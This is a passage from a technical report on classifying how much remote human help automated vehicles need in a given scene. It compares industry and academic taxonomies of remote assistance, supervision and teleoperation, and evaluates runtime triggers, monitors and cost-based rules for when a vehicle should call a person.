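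Koopman's argument about who decides is convincing when the vehicle waits for the answer. It is weaker when the vehicle asks early as a precaution and often settles the question before anyone replies, as Waymo's cars do. The argument for autonomy also has a gap, because a taxi that stops safely behind a row of cones has avoided a crash but still hasn't got through the scene. Not everyone still defines assistance by events. BSI included "event-driven" in its definition in 2022 but dropped it in 2023.

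The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Koopman describes what a service needs over months, while the consortium describes what a vehicle needs to stay safe. A scene's level concerns whether the vehicle can get through that scene. One test is to imagine that the connection fails just before the scene begins. If the taxi would still get through within the limits on risk and time, the scene is at the autonomy level, however many people are on standby. The taxi passes this test on an empty street but not at the cones.

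### Gates and switches

The supervision level contains two kinds of human involvement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them, for AI systems in general, by their place in the chain of causes that leads to a decision. In a constitutive role, a person is a "gate", and the process cannot produce a decision without them. In a corrective role, a person is a "switch" who can only prevent, change or override the result of a process that runs by default.

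One disputed boundary is between levels 5 and 6 of the older ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the system acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes. This changes the kind of causal role the person has, although the numbering makes it look like another small step.

The working definition of supervision used here has the same weakness, because it covers both confirming and vetoing. If nobody is available, a vehicle that needs confirmation stays where it is and may block the street, while one that needs someone ready to veto its mistakes drives on and may hit something. A car that asks for approval but proceeds after ten seconds of silence is of the second kind, whatever the wording on the operator's screen.

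Baum and Laux apply their distinction to an automated vehicle that needs a person's confirmation to change lanes. The vehicle also chooses its own route, which the person can override, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. The person may still be able to adjust the emergency braking's sensitivity in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement. The person therefore has a different role in each of the three decisions, and whether the vehicle is autonomous depends on the decision.

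This favours classifying scenes over classifying vehicles, although even one scene can involve several decisions. In the double-parked lorry scene, the person is a gate for the decision to overtake but has no part in choosing the gap in traffic. The definitions also work better for single requests than for a whole fleet. A person is a gate only if the process never reaches a decision without them, and a switch only if it always reaches one when left alone. A car that sometimes decides by itself and sometimes waits indefinitely fits neither definition unless each request counts as a separate process.

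The term "not watched" also needs care, because a vehicle nobody is watching may still send data to people. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, used published research and meetings with experts to diagram the states a vehicle passes through during a day's service. Their target state is "unmonitored automated driving", in which the vehicle still sends its position and status to a fleet manager. If it behaves oddly without reporting a fault, the fleet manager can ask a remote operator to start monitoring it.

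A fleet manager's involvement is at best weak grounds for classifying a scene as supervision, so an empty street stays at the autonomy level even when a fleet manager is following the vehicles on a map. The manager can see that a vehicle has stopped but cannot prevent the wrong turn that led to the stop. Wolf and colleagues are themselves uncertain whether overseeing a whole fleet gives a person enough awareness to intervene in one vehicle, and nobody has yet tested their diagram in real operation.

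### From answering a question to steering

The boundary between supervision and teleoperation is harder to place because there are no sharp divisions between the forms of remote help. In the simplest form, a person answers a question from the vehicle, such as whether an object is an empty bag. In the next, a person approves or rejects the vehicle's complete plan, such as crossing a solid line to get past a parked van.

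*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes six further forms from the research literature, listed here from least to most human control.

1. **Perception modification.** The person sees the objects the vehicle has detected, laid over the video, and draws an outline around a doubtful one. The software then treats that area as free or blocked and plans its own path.
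2. **Interactive path planning.** The software calculates many drivable paths, groups similar ones and offers the best of each group. The person picks one, and the vehicle refines and follows it. Later papers call this collaborative planning.
3. **Waypoint guidance.** The person clicks on points in a camera image or on a map, and software joins them into a path. The vehicle sets its own speed and can deviate from the points to some extent because of what it detects around it.
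4. **Trajectory guidance.** The person supplies both the path and the speed along it, and the vehicle only follows. In one version the person adds a few metres at a time, and the vehicle stops at the end of the last piece if no more arrives.
5. **Shared control.** The person uses a steering wheel and pedals, but a controller in the vehicle overrides commands that would cause a collision.
6. **Direct control.** The vehicle carries out the person's steering, accelerator and brake commands.

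The working definition puts the boundary between interactive path planning, in which a person picks one of the paths that the vehicle's software has planned, and waypoint guidance, in which the person supplies the path by drawing its points.

Perception modification can blur even this line. Suppose an operator marks areas as blocked until only one narrow route remains. Nominally, the operator has only corrected what the vehicle perceives, but in effect has drawn the path. A labeller can ask whether the software could have found the route from a truthful description of the street. If the operator had to invent obstacles to make the software choose that route, the scene is at the teleoperation level.

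### Where the taxonomies draw the line

Most taxonomies class waypoints as remote assistance and steering as remote driving, but they differ on trajectory guidance, which lies between the two. Majstorović and colleagues class it as remote driving because the person takes over perception and all planning. Hans and Walter list it as remote assistance. They attribute their list to Brecht and colleagues, but that group's 2024 evaluation puts trajectory guidance under remote driving.

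SAE International classifies remote involvement by who performs the dynamic driving task in real time. Giving a vehicle a new path around roadworks is therefore assistance, because the vehicle still does the driving. A remote driver "performs or completes" the work of watching the road and responding to it. SAE International does not discuss trajectory guidance, but if a vehicle follows a trajectory without checking for pedestrians, the person guiding it has to watch for them and would be a remote driver.

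This criterion is also hard to apply at the other end of the series. Recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, yet one of SAE International's own examples of remote assistance is an assistant identifying an empty bag in the road. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, note the contradiction in a footnote and call the classification unclear, but still classify such help as assistance. Koopman concludes from the same fact that assistants do perform some of a driver's safety tasks. SAE International could reply that the ADS still decides what to do with the assistant's answer, but the ADS has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about something it could not identify itself.

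Bogdoll and colleagues also tie the boundary to the SAE Levels. In their scheme, a Level 4 system stays at Level 4 if remote assistance gets it going again, but drops to Level 1 or 2 if it needs remote driving. Wendling put a vehicle that a person steers past an obstacle with a joystick at Level 3. The classifications differ partly because Wendling classified the design, while Bogdoll and colleagues let the level change during a trip.

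5GAA, an association of car makers and telecommunications companies, divides the work by time scale. Its *Tele-operated Driving* (2021) defines four types. The remote operator has no role in the first and only dispatches the vehicle in the second. In "indirect control" the operator makes tactical decisions, and in "direct control" the operator performs part or all of the driving task in real time. 5GAA expects a vehicle under indirect control to check and follow a trajectory it receives, so trajectory guidance counts as assistance in this scheme.

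5GAA equates its indirect and direct control with SAE International's remote assistance and remote driving. But SAE includes tactical decisions, such as when to overtake, in the dynamic driving task. 5GAA avoids contradicting SAE only by counting tactical decisions made in real time as direct control. A decision to go round a parked van would then be indirect control if the vehicle is waiting behind the van, but direct control if it is approaching at 40 km/h and needs the answer at once.

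### Where the person's input enters the vehicle

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, by Elisabeth Shi of BASt and eleven colleagues from research and industry, instead divides a driving system's work into three stages and proposes classifying by the stage at which the vehicle processes the person's input.

In the "sense" stage, the software locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will move. In the "plan" stage, it chooses a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, works out a path and sets a speed for each part of it. In the "act" stage, a controller turns this plan into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes. Input is remote assistance if the vehicle processes it only in the sense or plan stage, and remote driving if it goes directly to the controller, the steering or the brakes.

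At a construction site, an operator who reports that the left lane is closed contributes to the sense stage. An operator who tells the vehicle to pass on the right or clicks on waypoints contributes to the plan stage. An operator who turns the wheels contributes to the act stage, and only this operator is driving.

The operator's equipment does not determine the level of human involvement. Shi and colleagues describe a vehicle that has stopped because it mistook something like a shadow for an obstacle. The operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to show whether they would drive round the object or straight over it. This counts only as assistance, because the vehicle does not carry out the operator's movements. It uses them only to establish whether the object is real, then drives on by itself.

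This criterion also explains the disagreement about trajectory guidance. The person is assisting if the vehicle's planner checks the human-made trajectory and can change it, but driving if the trajectory goes straight to the controller. Researchers who classify trajectory guidance differently may have had different vehicles in mind.

| Source | What decides | Where a human-made trajectory belongs |
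|---|---|---|
| SAE International | Who performs the driving task in real time | Not discussed; remote driving if the vehicle does not watch the road |
| 5GAA | Whether the decision is tactical or real-time | Indirect control, meaning assistance |
| Majstorović and colleagues | How much of the software's work the person replaces | Remote driving |
| Shi and colleagues | The stage at which the vehicle processes the input | Either, depending on whether the planner can change it |
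| Working definition | Whether a person supplies the path | Teleoperation level |

Shi and colleagues' criterion is the most precise of these, but an inspector who watches the operator and the street cannot apply it without knowing how the software works. It also requires software with separate stages. Some newer driving systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands, so it may be impossible to say where sensing ends and planning begins.

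The stage at which human input enters is also a poor guide to danger. An operator who tells the vehicle to ignore an object contributes only to the sense stage, but if the object is real, the vehicle may drive into it. Shi and colleagues recognise this problem and require continuous monitoring when an assistant's input takes the vehicle outside its operational design domain (ODD), because the vehicle may no longer avoid collisions reliably there. Inside the ODD, the assistant can approve a manoeuvre and disconnect. A scene classed as remote assistance may therefore need a few seconds of a person's time or several minutes of close attention.

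### Ordering a stop

Some remote actions neither advise the vehicle nor drive it. An operator may press a button that makes the vehicle stop safely, release it to continue after a stop, switch off the ADS, or sound the horn. Wolf and colleagues call this remote intervention. It directly influences the vehicle's movement, status or visibility, and overrides the vehicle rather than cooperating with it. They group it with remote driving under "remote control", although its definition excludes driving.

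The term "remote intervention operator" adds to the confusion. According to DGITM (2024), the European Union's regulation on automated driving systems (ADS) defines this operator as someone outside the vehicle who must not drive it, while the ADS continues to perform the driving task. The operator may therefore be doing what Wolf and colleagues call remote assistance.

Other taxonomies put the order to stop almost everywhere.

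| Source | Where stopping the vehicle belongs |
|---|---|
| Majstorović and colleagues | Remote monitoring |
| 5GAA | Open to a person in indirect control |
| BSI | Outside remote assistance, if the intervention is immediate and safety-critical |
| Wolf and colleagues | Remote intervention, within remote control |
| Shi and colleagues | Remote assistance, when a person deactivates a defective vehicle |
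| Koopman | Remote supervision |
| SAE International | Remote driving, for a person who watches a car park itself and can stop it by releasing a button |

Maria-Magdalena Wolf and Frank Diermeyer of the Technical University of Munich co-wrote three of these documents, from 2022, 2025 and 2026, and each puts switching off a defective vehicle in a different category. The most recent choice, remote assistance, is the least convincing, because Shi and colleagues define remote assistance as information that helps a trip to continue, and switching off the vehicle ends the trip.

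Under the working definition, a scene in which someone must be ready to order a stop is at the supervision level, because the order is a veto and the software still carries out the stop. The level depends on whether someone needs to watch, so it applies even if nobody ever orders a stop. Releasing a stopped vehicle is a confirmation and belongs at the same level.

Use of the horn is harder to classify. An operator who sounds it to move a cow off the road has not watched, confirmed or vetoed anything in the ordinary sense, but the software still plans the motion, so supervision is the closest level. Headlights are even harder to classify, because SAE International counts using lights to make a vehicle more visible as part of the dynamic driving task. On a strict reading, an operator who flashes the headlights is driving.

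### How experts rated the forms of help

Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, asked which forms of help suit which problems. They started from an analysis of 2,629 disengagements (moments when a test vehicle's automation switched off) reported in California between December 2020 and November 2021. Of these, 2,082 (79%) had causes that a remote person could in principle deal with, such as errors in detecting objects or planning a path. The rest included faults in the steering or brakes and general software failures. The vehicles are now several generations old, so the proportions are a poor guide to what stops a current robotaxi.

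The reports rarely describe the street, so the researchers took matching scenarios from other studies and built five of them in a driving simulator:

1. In bad weather, the vehicle detects an object that does not exist and blocks a one-way street.
2. The vehicle cannot find the lanes at an unmapped construction site, where cones mark the way.
3. A wrongly parked car stands at the entrance to a junction, and the vehicle keeps giving way to it.
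4. A double-parked car blocks the lane beside a solid centre line.
5. The vehicle has to turn left across a busy oncoming lane and does not use the gap available.

Eight experts from universities and companies watched recordings of the scenarios and rated the six forms of help on a five-point scale. The criteria were the time needed, the risk from operator mistakes, robustness against network problems, the operator's mental load, and controllability, meaning how well the operator can judge a critical situation and respond to it. Brecht and colleagues introduced the criterion about mistakes because the usual safety measures assess the vehicle's path, which would be the same for every form of help.

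Direct control came last on every criterion except controllability, where it came first. Perception modification came first for time, network robustness and mental load, and last for controllability. The experts also ranked the forms for each scenario, with 1 as the best.

| Form of help | Phantom object | Construction site | Parked car at junction | Double-parked car | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
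| Perception modification | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Collaborative planning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Waypoint guidance | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trajectory guidance | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Shared control | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Direct control | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

In the three scenarios where the obstacle stands still and one fact or permission solves the problem, the experts preferred perception modification and collaborative planning, which both belong to the supervision level. At the construction site and the left turn, waypoint guidance, a form of teleoperation, ranked above both. This reversal gives some support to the working definition's boundary between choosing a path and drawing one, although other forms of teleoperation did not always follow the pattern. At the construction site, direct control and trajectory guidance still ranked below collaborative planning.

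The result for the left turn is the most doubtful. The experts preferred shared control and direct control there because the traffic keeps changing, but delay and a view through a screen make it hard for a remote driver to judge gaps in traffic. The experts had watched recordings and had not tried to make the turn themselves.

Trajectory guidance ranked fifth or last every time. The experts assumed that it had no collision avoidance and that the operator could not change a trajectory once the vehicle was following it. In an earlier simulation, it was slower than direct control but more robust against delay, so a version with collision avoidance might rank higher.

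Brecht and colleagues recommend that a fleet have shared control, collaborative planning and perception modification. Shared control came first in the experts' overall ranking because they thought it would work in the widest range of situations, even though assistance did better on most criteria. The workshop was small, included no fleet managers, and presented the six forms only as diagrams. It also assumed that all the vehicle's software was working. The recommendation is a reasonable starting point for trials with real vehicles, but it leaves out the simplest form of help, answering a question.

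### Are three levels too few?

The number of categories varies between sources. Shi and colleagues use two and treat monitoring as part of both. BSI's *Remote support for low speed automated driving systems* has three functions, including monitoring. 5GAA defines four types, and Koopman defines six roles, each of which a person can perform on site or remotely.

For driving scenes, the best way to add a fourth level would be to split supervision on request from continuous supervision. The split would matter for staffing, because one person can handle requests from dozens of vehicles in turn but can watch only one or a few at a time. It would also put gates and switches in different levels.

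Teleoperation could be split into two levels, one in which the remote operator supplies a path and one in which the operator steers, since these depend on the connection to different degrees. The split would give the scheme a fifth level and bring it closer to SAE International's distinction between remote assistance and remote driving.

Finer levels would make labelling harder. In the invented example with 100 scenes, the two labellers agreed on 50 autonomy scenes, 16 supervision scenes and 10 teleoperation scenes. If they agreed on the finer label for 12 of the 16 and 8 of the 10, their exact agreement would fall from 76 to 70 scenes. Finer levels would also leave fewer examples of each for training or testing software. In a collection of 10,000 scenes with 98% at the autonomy level, the other 200 would be split among four levels instead of two, an average of 50 scenes per level.

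The order of the levels is a more serious problem, because the working definition depends on a clear ranking. Watching a vehicle for three minutes may take more of a person's attention than drawing three waypoints in ten seconds, but drawing waypoints gives the person more control over where the vehicle goes. A five-level scale would have to rank attention against control, and fleets with different staff and networks would have good reasons to rank them differently.

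Another reason remote intervention would make a poor extra level is that ordering a stop ends or interrupts a vehicle's passage through a scene, so a vehicle never needs a stop order to get through one.

Three levels are enough for the ranking if each label also records the kind of help needed. For supervision, this is whether help is continuous or on request, and for teleoperation, whether the human provides a path or steers. The kinds of help don't need to be ranked, and labellers can leave them blank when unsure, but they can still affect what a fleet may do. For example, at a construction site with a poor connection, a path provided by a human may be safe enough when remote steering is not. A fleet that has only remote steering would then have to keep its vehicles out.

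## How can software decide which level a scene needs?

A vehicle has to choose a level while it drives, so it cannot study a scene for several minutes as a labeller can. Its software cannot directly measure whether a scene needs a person, so it uses triggers, which are measurable signs that often accompany that need, such as fog, a low confidence score or a long standstill. Every kind of trigger misses some scenes that need a person.

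### Six kinds of trigger

An operational design domain (ODD) check compares the conditions around the vehicle with those it is designed to operate in. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks this check down for automated lorries that drive between depots. For the check to work, the software has to classify each condition correctly, recognise when the conditions no longer fit the ODD, and then start a minimal risk manoeuvre.

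Classification alone is a large task. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, can recognise 232 road, sign, weather and other conditions without special training. The test used ten images per condition, mostly taken in daylight, each with one correct label. It therefore measures how often a model finds a condition that is present, but not how often it reports one that is absent.

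Even a perfect ODD check would miss some problems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits of a system's ODD don't always match those of the data its machine-learning components learned from. For example, an ODD may include daylight although the training images contained hardly any low winter sun. Some limits need no detection because they are known in advance. Hans and Walter mention planned takeovers for stretches of road or times of day when automated driving will not be available.

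Model uncertainty is a more direct sign of trouble. One way to measure it is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same neural network several times with random parts switched off and compares the outputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted about 113,000 simulated drives into ten groups by this measure. A drive failed if the vehicle crashed, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate was 1.01% in the least uncertain group and 14.96% in the most uncertain. A simple conversion turned the uncertainty into failure probabilities that were off by 1.4 percentage points on average. But a drive with low uncertainty can still fail, for example if a taxi confidently mistakes a queuing lorry for a parked one.

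Anomaly detectors measure how much a scene differs from the training data. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested several monitors on software that draws a lane map from camera images. They scored each monitor by the probability that it rates a random frame with a bad map as riskier than a random frame with a good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best anomaly detector scored 0.729. A monitor that had learned to predict errors from the network's internal state scored 0.780, and one that used only the finished map scored 0.825. Adding the internal state brought no measurable improvement, and tests on a planning system gave the same result. A fleet operator may therefore be able to monitor a supplier's software without access to its inner workings.

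Novelty is a weak trigger for human involvement because rare scenes are often easy. A taxi may be able to ignore a lorry carrying traffic lights, for example. A trigger based on novelty would also miss common scenes that can stop the taxi, such as a double-parked lorry.

A stuck timer fires when the vehicle has hardly moved for a set time. It requires no understanding of the scene, but the vehicle may already be blocking the road by the time it fires, and it never fires for a vehicle that drives into trouble without stopping. A separate safety monitor checks a few fixed rules, such as whether the path ahead is clear. It can catch errors in the main driving software, but only those its rules cover. For example, a rule about distance can't detect that the software has misread a hand signal.

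A vision-language model can take meaning into account. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) used one to judge whether a car responded correctly to an unusual scene, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or a fire hose across the lane. The model first predicted from part of a video whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, then compared this prediction with what the car did. This design distinguishes unusual scenes from wrong actions, since a car that drives past the billboard is behaving correctly.

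On 235 computer-generated clips, the method detected 77.3% of the wrong actions and passed 88.0% of the right ones. A variant with similar overall results caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to a harmless object, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard. It also took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, so it could review a drive afterwards but could not call for help in time.

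Compression can make such models much faster. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, a compressed model answered in about half a second. With another compression method, the model detected 10.6% of hazards, so a fleet operator has to retest a model after compressing it. Longer reasoning can also slow a model without improving its decisions. In *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a driving model that wrote out its reasoning before each plan took 1.71 seconds instead of 0.20, and its planning score was slightly lower.

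The table applies the six triggers to two versions of the lorry scene and to the police officer's hand signals.

| Trigger | Taxi is unsure whether the lorry is parked | Taxi confidently takes a queuing lorry for a parked one | Police officer waves the taxi on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Does not fire | Does not fire | Fires only if the ODD excludes people directing traffic |
| Model uncertainty | Fires | Does not fire | Fires if confidence is low |
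| Anomaly detection | Probably does not fire | Probably does not fire | May fire |
| Stuck timer | Fires after a wait | Does not fire before the taxi pulls out | Fires after a wait, unless a nearby pedestrian resets it |
| Safety monitor | Fires only if the taxi gets too close | Fires only once a collision threatens | Does not fire |
| Vision-language model | Fires if it recognises the doubt | May fire, if it interprets the scene correctly | May fire |

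The middle column describes the dangerous case. Only a second reading of the scene has much chance of catching a confident mistake early, but the results of Adejumo and colleagues suggest that it is still least reliable for hazards the car has missed.

### Ranking a fleet by urgency

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the second reading in a data centre. The system, developed at Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs, monitors many vehicles and ranks them for remote staff. Each vehicle sends a short message containing the lines of the road map, the objects it has detected with their predicted movements, and its planned path. A language model returns a description of the scene, an evaluation of the plan and an urgency score from 0 to 10.

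Three anchors define the score. A safe and efficient plan gets 0, a safe but inefficient one gets 5, and a plan with an immediate safety problem gets 10. A taxi's plan to wait needlessly behind a parked lorry would score about 5.

To train and test the system, the researchers built a dataset called VecEval from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Recordings of competent human drivers contain few bad plans, so the researchers made some. They sorted the drivers' paths into 15 groups, such as driving straight while accelerating or turning while braking, then replaced the driver's path in a scene with one from a different group. The new path is physically possible but often wrong for the scene, for example when the car speeds up towards the vehicle in front. A language model drafted the descriptions and scores, and people corrected them.

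VecEval has 12,754 training samples and 1,982 test samples. The main measure is the intervention failure rate. An answer fails if its score is lower than the human-checked score or more than 2 points higher. If the correct score is 5, for instance, a 7 passes and a 4 fails. This reflects the idea that missing an urgent case is worse than raising a needless alarm. FleetAgent's failure rate was 12.12%, compared with 15.14% for a general model that received the same information as text.

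That advantage is smaller than it looks. Only 289 of the test samples, or 15%, contain a synthetic bad plan. If every human plan should score 0 and every bad plan should score higher, a program that always answered 0 would fail on only 15% of the samples. The published failure rate also treats answering 9 when the correct score is 10 the same as answering 0. Peng and colleagues don't give a separate failure rate for the bad plans, which is the figure a fleet operator would most need.

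The small messages are a clearer success. Each takes 40.5 kilobytes, 625 times less than the camera images would, but it leaves out much of what a person would look at. Objects the vehicle failed to detect are missing, and a gesturing police officer appears only as a position, a heading and a predicted path.

FleetAgent took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, plus up to 0.2 seconds for transmission over a public 5G network. A car at 50 km/h covers about 61 metres in 4.4 seconds. The system could therefore help staff choose which stationary taxi to deal with first, but a score of 10 for an imminent collision would usually arrive too late to prevent it. The researchers tested the system only on recorded data, without remote staff.

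### A monitor that stops the vehicle first

The dependability cage, developed at Clausthal University of Technology for parcel vans, reacts before anyone has diagnosed the problem. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an on-board monitor that runs separately from the driving software and is connected to a remote control centre. The monitor calculates a safe zone from the van's speed and steering angle, and looks for obstacles there with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. It also checks whether the camera image is sharp enough, since darkness or a leaf on the lens can blur it.

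If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop and contacts the centre. A person then looks at the live sensor data and chooses what happens next. The system has four modes.

| Mode | Who controls the van | Closest scene level |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous driving | The software | Autonomy |
| Limited autonomous driving | The software, with a smaller safety distance, while a person watches and can stop it | Supervision |
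| Remote manual driving | The remote person | Teleoperation |
| Emergency stop | The van stands still until a person releases it | Stop |

If a rubbish bin narrows the road, the person selects limited autonomous driving and watches the van squeeze past it. If someone is playing with a ball in the road, the person waits until the way is clear and restores full autonomous driving. When leaves cover the camera, no remote mode helps, so the person asks the postman to wipe the lens.

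The monitor only detects when the van needs attention, and the person decides which level of involvement it needs. This avoids a hard classification problem, but the van has to stop at every alarm. It also causes alarms for scenes that turn out to need no help, such as the ball game, which a van could wait out by itself.

Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the system with a one-eighth-scale model car and then with a full-size vehicle on a test track in Brunswick. On the full-size vehicle, sunlight added noise to the LiDAR data, and the researchers had to filter out "ghost points" where nothing stood. They then drove the vehicle towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 metres per second. They report that the monitor detected the object and requested an emergency stop 1 metre before impact. If that was the distance left when braking began, it was too short, because even at 5 metres per second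 a car braking hard at 8 m/s² needs about 1.6 metres to stop. In another trial, the monitor detected a translucent bag over the camera.

These trials show that the parts work together, but the paper reports no rates of missed obstacles or false alarms. The researchers also built the mode-switching logic so that software can check it mathematically against the safety requirements. This check assumes that delays are negligible, and it covers only the switching logic, not whether the LiDAR detects every obstacle.

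### Escalating to a model instead of a person

*Patronus* (Pal, 2026), a driving system tested in simulation, replaces the remote operator with an onboard model. Twenty times a second, a conventional planner generates up to six options, such as keeping the lane, moving slightly sideways or stopping. It removes those that would bring the car too close to an obstacle. A slower model that processes images and text chooses among the rest.

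A timer runs whenever the car moves at less than 1.8 mph. After ten seconds, the car escalates if every option except stopping is blocked, or if the planner has also recorded a ten-second standstill. The model then writes an escape plan of up to ten commands, such as creeping forward or swerving by a given distance. The planner carries out the plan at about 3.4 mph, with emergency braking still active.

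The timer resets at red and amber lights, inside junctions, and when a pedestrian is within ten metres, because the car should usually wait in those situations. These exceptions prevent many false alarms, but they also cover some of the scenes that most need help. A police officer or road worker standing beside the car would keep resetting the timer, so the car could wait indefinitely even after that person had signalled it to go.

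In 36 simulated episodes totalling 33 minutes, the car escalated eight times. It carried out an escape plan in three cases and got no usable plan in the other five. It spent 23% of all driving time waiting for plans. Pal traces the failures to the connection between the two parts rather than to the model's understanding of the road. The software cut its request to the model at 1,200 characters, which removed the list of permitted commands, and it set no time limit for an answer. The planner also chose a new route after eight seconds and reset its own timer, so the ten-second standstill condition, though sensible on paper, could never be met.

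Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, send the question to a larger model in a data centre. A small model on board rates urgency as 0 for no hazard, 1 for caution, 2 for stop and 3 for a blocked lane. The car contacts the remote model in four cases:

- The car has just started.
- The urgency has risen.
- The urgency is above 0 and at least three seconds have passed since the last request.
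- Ten seconds have passed since the last request, whatever the urgency.

The last condition partly guards against confident mistakes, because the remote model processes the scene even when the small model has detected no problem. If human staff did these checks, one every ten seconds would amount to continuous supervision.

The remote model recommends a manoeuvre, and the car checks the advice before acting on it. It rejects advice that is too old or has low stated confidence. For a lane change, it also requires 20 metres of free space ahead and 10 metres behind.

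The researchers compared this arrangement with a car that contacted the remote model about every three seconds and with one that used only its on-board software. In 40 simulated runs each, both connected cars completed every task. The unconnected car completed 30 and failed at all ten roadworks, where it stopped but could not plan a lane change. The urgency rule cut requests by 54.1%, from 399 to 183. In a further test with network delays, each connected car completed 47 of 60 runs, but the car with the urgency rule took about two to four seconds longer to change lanes. The simulations had no pedestrians, traffic lights or dense traffic, so they did not test most of the scenes where human judgement is hardest to replace.

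Neither system escalates as this report uses the term, because no person becomes more involved. For the same reason, their answers are not remote assistance as SAE International defines it.

On a scale of human involvement, an on-board model counts as part of the vehicle. If Patronus gets past an obstacle within the risk limit, the scene is at the autonomy level, however long the computation took. In the five failed escalations, if the car had no other way forward, the scene needed a person or had no permitted level.

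The remote model is more awkward because it exposes a flaw in the earlier test for the autonomy level, which is to suppose that the connection fails just before the scene begins. Ma and colleagues' car cannot get past the roadworks without its connection, so it fails the test even though no person was involved. A better test is to suppose that no person answers. Both tests give the same result for a taxi that relies on human agents, but only the second measures human involvement for a car that relies on a remote model.

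A fleet could therefore replace all its agents with a remote model, report that every scene it passed was at the autonomy level, and still stop when the network failed. The scale would be correct but would not show that the fleet depended on the network. Labels need a separate note of whether the vehicle relied on a connection, and the risk estimate has to include the remote model's mistakes.

### When a call is worth making

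A trigger produces a signal, but the software still needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose that p is the probability that a scene needs a person, M is the cost of driving on without that help, and K is the cost of a call, including staff time and delay. Without a call, the expected cost is p × M. With a call, it is K, if the person always solves the problem. The vehicle should therefore call when

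p × M > K, or equivalently p > K ÷ M

Suppose calling a human carries a penalty of 1. If failing to call when help is needed carries a penalty of 20, because the taxi blocks a quiet street for a while, the software should call when the probability that it needs help exceeds 5%. If that failure may injure someone and carries a penalty of 500, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

The simulated drives in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* illustrate this, if we count each failure as a need for help. At a threshold of 5%, a vehicle would call for help in the most uncertain group, where 14.96% of drives failed, but not in the least uncertain one. At 0.2%, it would call for help in every group, because even the least uncertain drives failed 1.01% of the time, and the signal would be useless for choosing between scenes. The vehicle would then need a better signal, or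 it could reduce M by driving more slowly.

People can't solve every problem, so a fuller rule includes q, the probability that a call succeeds in time:

p × q × M > K

For the stag, q is close to zero, so a call is pointless however great the danger.

With three levels, the software compares three expected costs. The costs in this table are invented.

| Vehicle's choice | Scene needs no person | Scene needs supervision | Scene needs teleoperation |
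|---|---|---|---|
| Drive alone | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Ask for a confirmation | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Ask for a path | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Asking for a confirmation carries a high penalty when the scene needs a path, because the person may approve a plan that doesn't work. For each choice, the software multiplies the penalty under each of the three possible needs by the probability of that need, then adds the results.

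| Scene | Probability of needing no person, supervision, teleoperation | Drive alone | Ask for a confirmation | Ask for a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street | 99.9%, 0.08%, 0.02% | **0.12** | 1.01 | 6 |
| Cones at the edge of the lane | 90%, 8%, 2% | 12 | **1.98** | 6 |
| Detour through a car park | 5%, 25%, 70% | 165 | 35.3 | **6** |

At the cones, the taxi should ask for a confirmation even though there is a 90% chance that it needs no human help. Software that picks the most probable level would drive on and be wrong in one such scene in ten. With these costs, the taxi should ask for a path instead of a confirmation once the probability that it needs a path exceeds about 10%.

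This rule would make the fleet less safe when staff are short. When they are all busy, each further call delays someone else, so K rises and the rule allows more misses. To prevent this, the software should first exclude every choice whose risk exceeds the limit r in the working definition, then compare costs only among the rest. If no choice remains, the vehicle stops or stays out of the scene.

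### Why most alarms are false

Scenes that need a person are rare, so most alarms from even a good detector are false. Suppose that 1 scene in 1,000 needs help, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 95% (it fires in 95% of the scenes that need help) and a specificity of 99% (it stays off in 99% of those that don't). In 100,000 scenes, it would fire correctly in 95 and falsely in 999, so about 91% of its alarms would be false.

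Among 100,000 scenes, 100 need help, and the detector fires in 95 of them. It also fires in 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

The next table repeats the calculation for two other detectors. For one of them, it uses the rates that Adejumo and colleagues measured, treating wrong actions as if they were scenes that need help.

| Detector | Needed calls made | Needed calls missed | False alarms | Share of calls that are right |
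|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 77.3% sensitivity, 88.0% specificity | 77 | 23 | 11,988 | 0.6% |
| 95% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 95 | 5 | 100 | 49% |

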